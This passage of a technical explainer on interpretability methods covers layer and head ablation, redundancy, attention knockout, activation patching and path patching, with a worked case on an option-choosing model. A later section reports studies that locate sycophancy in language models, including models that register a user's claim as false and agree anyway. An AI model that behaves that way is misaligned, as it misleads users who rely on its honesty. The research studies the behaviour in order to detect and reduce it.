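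An interaction of either sign can also have a less interesting cause. If the intact score is only 60 points above guessing, no ablation can lower it by more than 60 points, so two unrelated layers that each lower it by 60 when muted alone will have an interaction of −60. Log-probability has no such floor. A positive interaction can arise when the model still performs well after one disturbance but not after two, which is a reason to compare the pair with matched control pairs.

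Interactions can be large and positive, meaning that ablating parts together does much more damage than their individual effects predict. In work by Gong and colleagues, ablating GPT-2 small's three name movers together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) studied transformers that reverse or sort sequences, and found that ablating a group of redundant early parts did 14 times the damage predicted from their individual results.

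Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, measured interactions between layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B by zeroing one head and one MLP block from different layers, separately and together, on three prompts of the "Mary and John" kind. Dividing the size of each interaction by |D(A)| + |D(B)| gave 0.07, 0.12 and 0.33. On this scale the invented layers in series score 0.5 and the redundant ones 14, so these interactions were modest. But they are weak evidence of how common redundancy is, because the search that selected the parts added them one at a time according to how much each improved the result, and so was unlikely to select both of two redundant parts.

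Khemais also measured, in five small transformers, how far the effect of ablating components together differed from the sum of their separate effects. The median difference was 0.30 logits. The contribution from within layers had a median of 0.31 and the contribution from between layers had a median of 0.59, but the two often partly cancelled, so a small overall interaction can hide larger ones. Khemais found no rule that predicts an interaction's sign and calls the results on Qwen "genuinely mixed".

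### Redundant on one prompt, needed on another

Whether a layer is redundant can depend on the prompt. An independent researcher gave Qwen1.5-1.8B a list of four fruits (peach, orange, grape and mango), then named three of them again and had the model supply the fourth. When the three were peach, orange and grape, the logit for "Mango" was 9.35 higher than the logit for "Orange", and zeroing the attention in layer 12 left 92.6 per cent of that lead. When the three were peach, mango and grape, "Orange" led by 10.72 logits, and zeroing the same attention removed the lead entirely.

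The researcher concluded that only layer 12 still carried the right signal because altering the prompt had corrupted every other path. But the altered prompt is an ordinary question with its own right answer, which the intact model gives. A simpler explanation is that the first count repeats the order of the list, so the model can answer by copying whatever followed "Grape", which is mango. On the altered prompt, copying gives the wrong fruit, and the model has to work out which one is missing. This is still a guess based on one pair of prompts, but shuffling the list would test it. More generally, muting is less likely to miss a layer that matters when the prompts are ones on which a shortcut and the intended method give different answers.

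### When hardly any single connection matters

Testing parts one at a time can miss almost an entire circuit. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, further trained eight models so that each of four behaviours could run through fewer connections between heads and MLP blocks. The resulting circuits had between 3 and 1,976 connections. Senthil Kumar then replaced what each connection carried, one connection at a time, with values from an altered prompt. This lowered accuracy by 5 points or more for a median of only 2.5 to 15 per cent of the connections, depending on the behaviour. For circuits of matching accuracy in the original models, the median was zero.

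By contrast, cutting all of a circuit's connections together lowered median accuracy on the "Mary and John" sentences from 0.99 to 0.52, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing. Cutting the same number of random connections left it at 0.98. Some individual effects probably fell below the 5-point threshold, but the smallest circuits suggest that redundancy matters too. In circuits with at most eight connections, the median share of connections that mattered individually was 100 per cent.

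A circuit of 13 connections has 78 pairs and 8,192 subsets, few enough that Senthil Kumar could test every subset in 19 circuits of that size or smaller. Eleven of the 19 contained no smaller set of connections that still performed the behaviour. In every circuit where Senthil Kumar tested all pairs, including circuits of only three connections, at least one pair interacted.

### Designs that detect redundancy, and their cost

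A model with 32 layers has 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs of layers and 2³² ≈ 4.3 billion subsets. If muting one subset and scoring the model on a set of prompts takes a minute, testing all the pairs takes a little over eight hours and testing all the subsets takes more than 8,000 years. Testing every pair is still not enough if any one of three layers can carry the information, because muting two of them leaves the third.

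| Design, for 32 layers | Ablations to score | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mute each layer | 32 | Redundant layers |
| Mute each window of seven layers | 26 | Redundant layers far apart |
| Mute one suspected layer together with each other layer | 31, plus the single layers | Redundancy that does not involve the suspect |
| Mute every pair | 496, plus the single layers | Redundancy among three or more layers |
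| Mute every subset | About 4.3 billion | Opposing heads within a layer |

Muting a window of adjacent layers together is the first step that takes the least work, and some evidence suggests that it suits the problem. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) classified connections in the "Mary and John" circuit by whether a later part needed all of its inputs (AND), needed any one of them (OR), or added them up. The OR connections usually joined functions in nearby layers. However, the name movers' backups and the Hydra effect show that a substitute can also lie in a later layer, outside a narrow window.

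When a researcher already suspects a set of parts S, Gong and colleagues' method avoids testing every combination by ablating S and measuring how much more each remaining part matters than it did in the intact model. If S is a single layer and the measure is the drop in the score, this increase is exactly the interaction I(A, B). If S is larger, the increase is the sum of that part's interactions with every combination of parts in S. The number of runs still grows only in proportion to the number of parts tested.

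Gong and colleagues scored how well different methods ranked the eight backup heads in GPT-2 small above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Their method scored 0.941, and the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. They prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part until the starting set of heads, S, is ablated. Their method's score fell to 0.40 when they instead ablated other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so it was not just detecting a disturbed model. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) likewise found, in a vision model, that compensation depended on what the ablated block had computed and not on the size of the disturbance. Gong and colleagues' method did less well in twelve further tests, where the average rank correlation between its ranking and measured repair was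 only 0.12. The method also needs a starting set, and a sweep in which no layer appears to matter doesn't supply one.

A researcher can also reverse the test by running the model on an altered prompt and restoring one part's original activation, which is called activation patching. If either of two parts is sufficient, restoring one brings the behaviour back, although ablating one does nothing. If the behaviour needs both, ablating one breaks it, but restoring one doesn't help. The fruit study illustrates the second case. Restoring either of two heads in layer 12 recovered 17 per cent of the effect, and restoring both recovered 75 per cent. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the difference between the two tests' results is an interaction between the part and everything that bypasses it. In GPT-2 medium, the two tests' rankings of heads for the "Mary and John" sentences had a correlation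 of only 0.15. Testing each layer both ways takes about twice as many runs as a single sweep.

The researcher can check for compensation directly by muting the layer while holding a later part's output at its value from the unmuted run, as Gong and colleagues did with the backup heads. If the behaviour falls further than it did when only the layer was muted, the later part was compensating for some of the damage. This takes one extra run for each later part, and the parts have to include MLP blocks, which supplied almost all of the compensation for layer 23 in McGrath and colleagues' model.

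## Narrowing a result from a layer to heads and token links

Once muting has pointed to a layer or a window of layers, four kinds of test can narrow the result:

| Test | What the researcher changes | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating heads | The output of one head or a group of heads | Which heads the behaviour needs |
| Blocking token links | Attention from chosen tokens to chosen other tokens | Which tokens the information passes between |
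| Activation patching | Internal values, which the researcher copies from a run on another prompt | What the information is about, and which tokens hold it at each layer |
| Path patching | What one part passes to one later part | Which parts affect each other directly |

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends starting with coarse tests and leaving path patching until last, because that method requires guessing which parts are connected.

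### A model that follows an option's name

In *Deneb-Vritra* (November 2026), Khan and colleagues muted whole layers of one model, Laya, and then ran the first three of these tests on it. Laya has 421 million parameters. It reads a text and a question and picks one of several options, each with a short name, such as "billing", and a one-sentence description. A marker token precedes each option, and the model computes the option's score from the vector at that marker. Laya is an encoder, so its tokens can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

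Khan and colleagues tested whether a model uses the description that is supposed to define each option. They moved each option's name onto another option's description. A model that relied on descriptions would still pick the option with the right description. On a sample of 320 questions, their fine-tuned version of Laya picked the option with the right name and the wrong description 66.9 per cent of the time. It answered 90.3 per cent of the questions correctly when the names were in their original places.

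Muting whole layers had only a modest effect. Khan and colleagues mean-ablated the attention in each of the 28 layers (numbered from 0), one layer at a time. Muting layer 12 lowered the error rate the most, to 54.7 per cent, but it also lowered accuracy with the original names, to 85.0 per cent. Muting layer 0, 2, 10, 11 or 15 also lowered the error rate by at least 5 points. From these results alone, a researcher might conclude that the model picks up names around layer 12 and that no layer matters very much.

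### Ablating heads

The obvious next step is to ablate the heads one at a time and then in groups. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, describes a careful way to choose the groups. It uses activation patches, but the same steps work for ablation:

1. Intervene on each head alone, using one set of prompts, and rank the heads by their effect.
2. Intervene on the top 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on together, using a second set of prompts, and choose a group size.
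3. Test the chosen group once, on a third set.
4. Repeat the test with random groups of the same size.

The hook must act on each head's output before the layer mixes the heads. Heads also need to be tested in groups, because the effect of muting several together need not equal the sum of their individual effects. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, selected groups of five heads in three models of seven to eight billion parameters and ablated all 31 non-empty subsets of each group. One head caused most of the damage to arithmetic in Qwen, whereas the damage to answers about digits in Llama came from the five heads together.

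Ablating any single one of Laya's 448 heads changed the error rate by at most 8.8 points, or 7 of the 80 questions used for the ranking, which Khan and colleagues consider within the noise. They then ablated groups of heads and tested the model on two sets of options that they had not used for the ranking. Ablating the top ten heads lowered the error rate from 75.0 to 66.9 per cent, while ablating ten random heads lowered it to 73.6 per cent on average. Ablating the top 80 heads lowered it to 29.4 per cent, but accuracy with the original names also fell, to 41.9 per cent. With 80 random heads ablated, that accuracy was still 85.2 per cent, so the top heads have important functions besides passing on names.

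Choosing heads by where they attend would not have helped, because the correlation between a head's attention from the markers to the names and the effect of ablating it was 0.01.

### Blocking links between tokens

Ablating a head removes everything it does, at every token. A researcher who suspects a particular transfer of information can use attention knockout to remove only that:

1. Divide the tokens by role. In Laya the roles are marker, name, description, question and text.
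2. Block attention from one role to another in every head of a window of layers.
3. As a control, block attention from the same tokens to other roles in the same layers.
4. Repeat the knockout in single layers inside the best window.

When Khan and colleagues blocked each marker's attention to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17, the error rate fell from 66.9 to 16.2 per cent. Accuracy with the original names was almost unchanged, at 90.0 per cent. Blocking these links in layers 16 to 19 instead gave a slightly lower error rate of 15.0 per cent. Among single layers, blocking them at layer 16 had the largest effect, lowering the error rate by 41.2 points. Blocking the markers' attention to the question, the text or the other options changed the error rate by no more than 5.9 points in any four-layer window.

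Yet muting all of layer 16 had lowered the error rate by less than 5 points, probably because the markers also attend to the descriptions there. Blocking their attention to the descriptions in layers 14 to 17 raised the error rate to 86.2 per cent. Muting the whole layer removes both kinds of link, and their effects on the choice largely cancel. The head ablations fit this explanation, since layer 16 contains some of the heads that most favour the name and some that most oppose it.

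It is less clear why layer 12 came out best. Several heads in layers 11, 12 and 15 had comparatively large effects, although the markers hardly attended to the names through them. These heads may do an earlier step, such as bringing information from the text to the name tokens. Something must do this, because accuracy was still 90.3 per cent when the markers' attention to the text was blocked in all 28 layers. But Khan and colleagues did not test what the heads in layer 12 do.

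They conclude that whole-layer muting leads to the same region as the knockouts. That is true if the region is the middle of the model, but muting lowered the error rate by at least 5 points in six layers, and only layer 15 is within the range covered by the two best knockout windows, layers 14 to 19. Muting whole layers was a reasonable way to narrow the search, but it pointed to the wrong layer for the transfer from name to marker and reduced ordinary accuracy more than the knockouts did.

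The knockout also blocks links that the model uses to answer correctly when it has only the names. When Khan and colleagues deleted the descriptions from all 951 of their questions, accuracy was 83.8 per cent with the links to the names intact and 61.5 per cent with those links blocked in layers 14 to 17. The test with the original names could not detect this side effect because the name and the description in that test point to the same option, so the model can answer from either.

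### Activation patching

Knockout shows which tokens the information passes between, but not what the information is. Activation patching can narrow this down by comparing two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the procedure roughly as follows:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect and have different answers, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on one of them, the source, and store its internal values.
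3. Run the model on the other prompt, but overwrite the values at one place with the stored ones.
4. Measure how far the output moves towards the source's answer.
5. Repeat for every layer, part or token position of interest.

The difference between the prompts determines what the test can find. Patching between prompts about the Colosseum and the Louvre locates information about the landmark, while patching between an English and an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would locate information about the language. The test cannot show whether a part matters if its output is the same on both prompts.

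Copying values from an altered prompt into a normal run is ablation by resampling. In the opposite direction, where values from a normal prompt may restore the behaviour on an altered one, the usual measure is

restored share = (patched score − altered score) / (normal score − altered score)

A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it restored the normal score completely.

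Khan and colleagues ran Laya on questions with the original names and copied its residual stream into a run with the names moved. Each patch covered one kind of token after one layer. They measured how far the option with the right description led the best other option. The table gives the share of this lead that patching restored for the two sets of options they had not used to choose layers or heads.

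| Tokens patched | Layer 12 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markers | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Names | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

Restoring the markers before layer 13 has no effect, because they then attend to the misplaced names. Restoring them from layer 16 on recovers most of the decision. Restoring the names works only until about the same point, because by then the information has already moved to the markers. Patching the description, question or text tokens never restores more than 0.05. The transfer from names to markers therefore happens mostly around layer 16, consistent with the knockout results.

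The value of 1.00 at layer 24 doesn't show that the layer itself is important. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patched value carries the results of everything earlier in the source run. In their invented example, an attention head brings "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two to predict "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, although the head is just as necessary. The informative part of the table is where the numbers change.

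A patch can also carry more than the researcher intended. Quirke copied the output of a head in Qwen from prompts about adding times to prompts about subtracting them, and the log-probability of the answer to the addition rose by 1.209 nats. It rose by 1.338 nats when the output came from another subtraction prompt, so the first rise is not evidence that the head holds an instruction to add. The head was passing on something broader than the operation. Two earlier tests had not revealed this. Ablating the group of five heads that includes this head had hurt questions about time much more than other questions, and restoring its output on the same prompt had repaired most of the damage.

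Patching every small part of a large model takes too many runs. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for one 1,024-token prompt in a model of 70 billion parameters. They therefore estimate the effects first:

estimated effect = (value on the other prompt − value on this prompt) · gradient of the score

The gradient measures how much the score changes when the value changes slightly. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass give an estimate for every part, and the researcher patches only the parts with the largest estimates. The estimate can miss a part when its direct effect on the output nearly cancels its effect through later parts. It can also miss a part when an attention weight is close to 0 or 1, because small changes then hardly move the weight, although a large change would. Kramár and colleagues developed corrections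 for both problems.

### When removal and restoration point to different layers

Ablation and restoration agreed fairly well in Laya once the researchers looked at the right tokens, but the two tests can disagree. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on the attention heads of TabPFN-2.5, a model that predicts missing values in tables. The model has 18 layers, with three heads per layer in the attention they studied. In one task, the model had to predict a·b + c from the other entries in the row, which were a, b and c.

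Ablating head 2 had its largest effect in layer 0, at 0.076 standard deviations, about five times the largest effect of either other head. Restoring head 2 in a run with shifted inputs helped most in layer 6. These are separate heads that share a number. Heads 0 and 1 showed no such mismatch, with both tests peaking in layers 12 and 13. In a second task, computing the square of the sum of 50 entries, ablating head 2 did the most damage in layer 16. Restoring it had its largest effect in layer 13, but moved the prediction away from the right value. These two synthetic tasks show that ablation and restoration can have their largest effects in different layers, but they can't show how common such mismatches are.

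Gupta and colleagues also restored the entire residual stream after each layer, which recovered about 100 per cent of the prediction at every depth. This would happen in any network of this kind, because once the residual stream has its normal value, the remaining layers do exactly what they would in a normal run. The result is therefore not evidence for their interpretation that the information is highly distributed.

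Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, explains why the two tests can disagree. Suppose each part adds some amount to the score. Removing a part takes away the whole amount that it adds on that prompt. Patching it changes the score only by the difference between what it adds on the two prompts. An invented example shows how far apart these can be:

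| | Adds on the normal prompt | Adds on the altered prompt | Effect of removing it from the normal run | Effect of restoring it in the altered run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 5 | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| Head B | 2 | −2 | −2 | +4 |

Head A looks more important than head B under removal, but less important under restoration. This might be because head A does some preparation that every prompt needs, while head B carries the information that distinguishes the two prompts. The TabPFN head in layer 0 may resemble head A, although Gupta and colleagues did not establish this.

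Khemais notes that redundant heads can produce an even sharper disagreement without self-repair. Suppose two heads each add 3 on the normal prompt and 0 on the altered one, the rest of the model always subtracts 1, and the answer is right when the total is positive. The totals are 5 and −1. Removing either head from the normal run leaves 2, so the answer stays right, but restoring either head in the altered run raises the total from −1 to 2, which makes the answer right.

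*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) therefore proposes patching in both directions and combining the results. Restoration alone has another problem in automated searches that test one part at a time. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* gives the example of a later part that needs two inputs. Restoring the first input changes nothing, so the search discards it as irrelevant but leaves it at its normal value. Restoring the second input then brings the answer back, so the search reports only the second. If it had tested them in the opposite order, it would have reported only the first.

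### Path patching

Patching a head changes the input to everything after it, so the result doesn't show which later part made the difference. Path patching follows one connection. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced it to find the circuit for the "Mary and John" sentences in GPT-2 small. To test the connection from a sending head to a receiving part, they did the following:

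1. Run the model on the original sentence and on one with other names, and store the output of every head in both runs.
2. Run the original sentence again with the sending head's output from the other sentence. Hold all other heads at their original outputs and let the MLP blocks recompute.
3. Record the input that reaches the receiving part in this run.
4. Run the original sentence once more, giving only the receiving part the recorded input. Let everything after it run normally, and measure the change in the answer.

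Holding the other heads fixed blocks every route from the sender to the receiver that passes through another attention head, so the remaining effect travels along the residual stream or through MLP blocks.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first made the final vector the receiver, which led them to the three name movers. Then they made the name movers' queries the receiver, since these determine where the heads attend. This led to four heads in earlier layers that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Tracing the values of those four heads led to heads that detect the repetition. Ablating single heads could not have revealed this chain, because it would have shown only that each head mattered.

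Heimersheim and Nanda explain that path patching also distinguishes two arrangements that look the same under ordinary patching. In the first, part A affects the output only through part B. In the second, A affects the output directly, and B responds to A by strengthening or weakening the same signal. Patching A or B changes the answer in both cases, but only the second has a direct path from A to the output.

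In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) extended the method to test a whole set of connections at once. The researcher lists the paths thought to matter, sends the normal text along them and unrelated text along all the others, and checks how closely the model's loss matches its normal loss. They tested the standard explanation of induction heads this way in a small model with two attention layers and no MLP blocks. It accounted for only 28.2 per cent of the effect of the model's two induction heads. A refined version, in which heads in the first layer could also pass on information about the token at their own position, accounted for 48.6 per cent. A researcher can therefore identify the right heads and still miss much of the information that passes between them.

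Khan and colleagues did not use path patching on Laya. Path patching could show whether the heads in layers 11 and 12 act by changing the name tokens that the markers attend to a few layers later.

### How far the option-name result extends

Khan and colleagues wrote down numerical predictions before running their experiments, and nine of the 12 they could score were wrong. They had expected the markers to pick up the names in layers 0 to 7, but blocking the links there lowered the error rate by at most 0.6 points. They had also expected the ten most important heads to account for at least half of the total effect of the heads that favour the name, but they accounted for 29 per cent. The prediction about patching was one of the three that held. No third party time-stamped the predictions, but a record with so many failures is unlikely to have been written to fit the results. The failures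 also show how unreliable guesses about location can be, even from people who know the architecture well.

The data are narrow because one language model wrote all 951 questions, which use only four sets of options and average about 100 tokens. In longer texts, many of Laya's layers could not attend to the whole input, so Laya might move the information differently.

The knockouts gave similar results in five versions of the model, with the best window at layers 14 to 17 in four of them and at 16 to 19 in the other. This is weaker evidence than five independent replications, because all five share an architecture and four are fine-tuned from the fifth. Khan and colleagues had trained two of the versions on questions with replaced or misplaced names, and these two followed the name in only 11.2 and 15.9 per cent of cases. When the researchers blocked the markers' attention to the descriptions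 in layers 14 to 17, the rates rose to 55.9 and 58.1 per cent. The training had left the links to the names in place, which the original scores alone would not have shown. These versions followed the descriptions only because the descriptions now had a stronger influence.

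## Why a located layer is not yet a circuit

Even the attention links that Khan and colleagues found in Laya are a localisation and not a circuit, because they don't explain how the model turns a name into a choice. To claim a circuit, researchers have to identify its parts, how they connect and what each one computes. They also have to show that these parts can produce the behaviour without the rest of the model, and correctly predict what the model will do on new inputs. Muting a layer's attention gives only some of this evidence.

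| A circuit claim needs | What muting a layer can supply | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The parts | A layer whose attention the behaviour needs | Which heads matter, and which MLP blocks |
| The connections | With a suitable ablation, evidence that information has to move between tokens there | Which earlier parts supply the information and which later parts use it |
| What each part computes | Nothing direct | The whole question |
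| Sufficiency | Nothing, unless the researcher ablates everything else instead | Whether the parts can produce the behaviour alone |
| Correct predictions | A guess that the layer also matters on similar prompts | What happens on prompts of a new kind |

### Sufficiency, computation and prediction

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, define sufficiency and necessity over the connections between heads and MLP blocks. Let E be all the connections in the model and C the connections in the proposed circuit. Every connection outside the chosen set carries values from an altered prompt:

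sufficiency = accuracy when only the connections in C carry their normal values

necessity = accuracy when only the connections in E but not in C carry their normal values

A good circuit scores high on the first test and low on the second. Muting a layer is a crude version of the second test, in which C is everything the layer's attention passes on.

Ablation can't establish what a part computes, even when other kinds of evidence agree with it. The result for the head in Qwen, whose output failed to carry addition into prompts about subtracting times, was typical. Quirke ran that kind of test in about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type, and the requested operation didn't clearly move with the heads' output in any of them. The technique can work, since it did transfer a task in another setting, where the receiving prompt didn't specify one. The heads may still help to select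 the operation, but ablating them, reading information from them and restoring their output can't establish that they do.

A label based on damage is most likely to fail when it is used to make predictions. Jonas and Kording's "Donkey Kong transistor" was needed by Donkey Kong but not by the other two games, so someone relying on the label would expect a fourth game to start without it. Someone who knows that the transistor helps to add numbers would expect the fourth game to fail if it needs that addition to start. The lesion results fit both accounts equally well, so only testing a new game could show which is right.

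### Three locations for sycophancy

Studies can locate the same behaviour in very different places. In 2026, researchers located sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) in a single MLP weight matrix, in a small set of attention heads in the middle layers, and in heads that also register false statements.

The first location comes from Noël's *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*. A weight matrix stretches some directions of its input more than others. In ten of eleven open models, Noël found one MLP matrix where shrinking the most strongly stretched direction made the model choose the user's wrong answer less often. Strengthening the same direction produced sycophancy on neutral prompts, and shrinking it too far damaged other abilities.

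In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied models that give a right answer and then abandon it when the user expresses doubt. They trained simple classifiers to detect this from a model's internal values. In Gemma-3-4B, the classifiers' best accuracy at any layer was 99.6 per cent on the residual stream and 97.3 per cent on MLP outputs. Only a few attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, gave high accuracy.

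They then used the classifiers to steer the models away from giving in. The table shows the percentage of right first answers that each model abandoned:

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Steering the heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Steering MLP outputs | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Adding a random vector to the heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |

The classifiers could detect the behaviour from the MLP outputs almost perfectly, but steering those outputs had little benefit. In Llama it worked no better than adding a random vector to the heads, and it made Gemma slightly worse. Information can therefore be easy to detect in a place where changing it has little effect.

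The third location comes from *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, in which Pandey compared two tasks in twelve models. In one, a user states a belief and asks whether it is correct, and in the other, the model judges whether a statement is true. The heads that responded most differently to true and false claims were largely the same in both tasks. Using path patching in several models, Pandey also found that the same connections between heads mattered for agreeing with a false belief and for lying on instruction.

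### How many heads Pandey silenced

In Gemma-2-2B, Pandey zeroed the 13 of 208 heads that appeared in the top 15 for both tasks. This raised agreement with wrong users from 28 to 81 per cent, while accuracy on factual questions moved only from 69 to 70 per cent. An AI-generated news article, gentic.news' *Georgia Tech Finds AI Knows When You're Wrong — Agrees Anyway*, wrongly attributes this result to a single head.

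If silencing the heads makes Gemma more sycophantic, they normally help it to disagree, so "sycophancy heads" would be a misleading name. The direction of the effect also limits what the result shows about Pandey's main conclusion, that models notice the error and agree anyway. The jump to 81 per cent comes from prompts on which Gemma would otherwise have resisted, so it doesn't show what happens inside the model on the 28 per cent where it already agreed.

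The heads seem to pass on the information that a claim is false rather than compute it. In Gemma, the most important heads attend to the same punctuation and template words whether the user is right or wrong. Pandey infers that the information about correctness is already present at those tokens when the heads read it. An earlier part of the model must therefore have put it there.

The same experiment had the opposite result in Qwen3-8B. The intact model agreed with every wrong user in the test, and zeroing its 25 shared heads lowered agreement by 61 points. Pandey suggests that whether agreement rises or falls depends on the balance of influences in each model. That is plausible, but a full account of the circuit should predict the direction of the change before anyone runs the ablation.

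The sufficiency results are also hard to interpret. Pandey ablated all 1,600 attention heads in Phi-4 and then restored one. With only that head working, the model agreed with wrong users in 41 per cent of prompts, compared with 1 per cent for the intact model, so the head didn't reproduce a behaviour that the intact model usually shows. A model with one working head might say "yes" to almost anything. Comparing how often it agrees with users who are right and users who are wrong would test this.

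In the largest models, one of the methods no longer gives evidence that the shared heads are necessary. Mean-ablating the 57 shared heads of Llama-3.1-70B, about 1 per cent of its heads, changed agreement by 3.5 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −10 to +17. Removing the direction associated with false claims from the residual stream raised agreement by 10.5 points. Pandey attributes the difference to redundancy, which would fit the backup heads in smaller models. However, the interval includes 10.5 points, so ablating the heads could have as large an effect as removing the direction.

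### Whether the findings conflict

The three studies measure slightly different behaviours. Noël's models choose between fixed answers, Genadi and colleagues' models reconsider an answer they have already given, and Pandey's models confirm or reject a belief that the user states. Even with one kind of question, the rate of sycophancy depends on how the user expresses an opinion. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counts only questions that a model answers correctly in both orders of the options, then checks whether a user's wrong opinion changes the answer. In all three models it tested, repeating the opinion over several turns or describing the wrong option produced more sycophancy than stating the opinion once.

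An older result seems to contradict Pandey's more directly. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) reports that knocking out selected heads in Llama-2-13B reduced how often the model apologised when challenged, from 100 to 18 per cent, and raised its accuracy after the challenge from 30 to 44 per cent. Those heads attended especially to the user's words of doubt, as did the heads that Genadi and colleagues found.

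A simple account can explain both results. Let f be the strength of the signal that the user's claim is false, and u the pressure from the user's opinion. The model disagrees when f − u is positive. Suppose f is 3 and u is 2. Removing the heads that carry f gives −2, and the model agrees. Removing the heads that carry u gives 3, and the model disagrees more firmly. Both sets of heads affect sycophancy, but in opposite directions, so a layer that contains both could appear unimportant when muted. This account doesn't explain Qwen3-8B, unless the shared heads there also carry some of the pressure.

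The disagreement about MLP blocks is harder to resolve. Kumarappan and Mujoo, in *Not Just RLHF*, studied models that adopt a wrong answer from other AI agents. They used activation patching to trace the error to layers 14 to 18, where attention carried the effect and the MLP contribution was negligible. Noël's results point to an MLP matrix instead.

Part of the explanation may be that patching misses an MLP block that pushes towards agreement equally on both prompts, even though changing the block's weights could alter the answer. The studies also examined different behaviours and may have used different models.

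Pandey offers some evidence that attention and MLP blocks both matter in the same model. In Qwen2.5-72B, ablating the MLP block in layer 78 increased the preference for agreeing by 4.70 logits, while ablating the one in layer 70 reduced it by 1.72. Of the eight MLP blocks tested before the region with the shared heads, seven changed what those heads wrote along the sycophancy direction. Several later blocks had large effects on the answer but little effect on the heads' output.

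This suggests a route in which earlier MLP blocks influence the information the heads carry, and later ones help turn that information into an answer. Noël's matrix could belong to either stage or lie on a separate route. Nobody has traced the whole route in one model with one set of prompts. A useful first step would be to shrink the direction in Noël's matrix and record the output of Pandey's heads. If their output changes, the matrix acts before them or through them, and if only the answer changes, it acts after them or by another route.

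### Where a change works

Noël's experiment also raises the older question of whether the best place to change a behaviour is the place where the model normally produces it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this for facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* Earlier researchers had used a form of activation patching to find the layers that mattered most for recalling a fact, then edited MLP weights in those layers to replace it. Hase and colleagues compared the two steps fact by fact and found that the strength of the patching effect in a layer barely predicted how well an edit there would work. Edits often succeeded in layers that patching had not identified.

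Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can add a new answer that outweighs the old one without changing the parts that retrieved the old one. The original localisation may still be right about where information matters during a normal run, but that is a separate question from where an engineer should intervene.

Noël reduced sycophancy by changing one matrix, and Genadi and colleagues reduced it by adding vectors to some heads. Neither result proves that the changed part helps determine whether the intact model agrees with the user. This matters less to someone who only wants a less sycophantic model, provided that the change works on new prompts and doesn't damage other abilities.

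### Different circuits that do the same thing

Two researchers who find different heads for sycophancy in the same model might not have found two mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues show why with a simpler behaviour, continuing a repeated sequence of unrelated words. Given A B C D, some other words, and then A B C, the model has to predict D.

They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training data, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They then used an automated method that removes connections one at a time and leaves out those whose removal hardly changes the output. With five Pythia models, five conditions and three repetitions, this gave 75 circuits.

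At first the circuits seemed specialised. Circuits for rare words were larger in all but the smallest model, and two circuits from the same band shared slightly more connections than two from different bands. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4B, pairs from the same band shared an average of 38.5 per cent of their combined connections, and pairs from different bands shared 36.6 per cent.

The difference between bands almost disappeared when Bayat Makou and colleagues tested what the connections did. They started with only the connections common to all five conditions, then added those found in just one. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 75.6 points on the band where they had found the added connections and by 73.3 points on the others. If the added connections were specialised for rare or common words, they should have helped much less on the other bands.

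Repeating the search within one band also gave different circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27 per cent of the connections appeared in all three repetitions. Yet a circuit from one repetition worked almost as well on another repetition's test prompts as on its own. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this pattern "phantom specialization". When several routes through the model can produce the same behaviour, small differences between prompts can determine which route the search keeps.

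Almost all of these circuits would pass the usual tests of necessity and sufficiency. Removing any of them reduced accuracy to zero or nearly zero, and in every model but the smallest, each circuit recovered at least 80 per cent of the intact model's accuracy. Since many circuits can pass both tests, a single search can't identify *the* circuit. It is safer to base a claim on connections that appear in most repetitions. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered 99 per cent or more of what was missing from the core shared by all five.

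How finely a researcher tests a circuit also affects the result. In Pythia-1.4B, the fully shared core scored 85 points higher when Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection from its heads and MLP blocks than when they kept only the connections in the core. Keeping or removing whole heads can therefore make an incomplete circuit look complete, and muting a whole layer is an even coarser test.

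The method can detect real specialisation. In small transformers that Bayat Makou and colleagues trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, it found circuits that differed in structure and function. The main result covers models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and a very simple task, with a smaller replication on grammatical agreement. This result doesn't rule out specialisation at particular token positions, or in features inside a head or MLP block.

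### A behaviour that attention muting would miss

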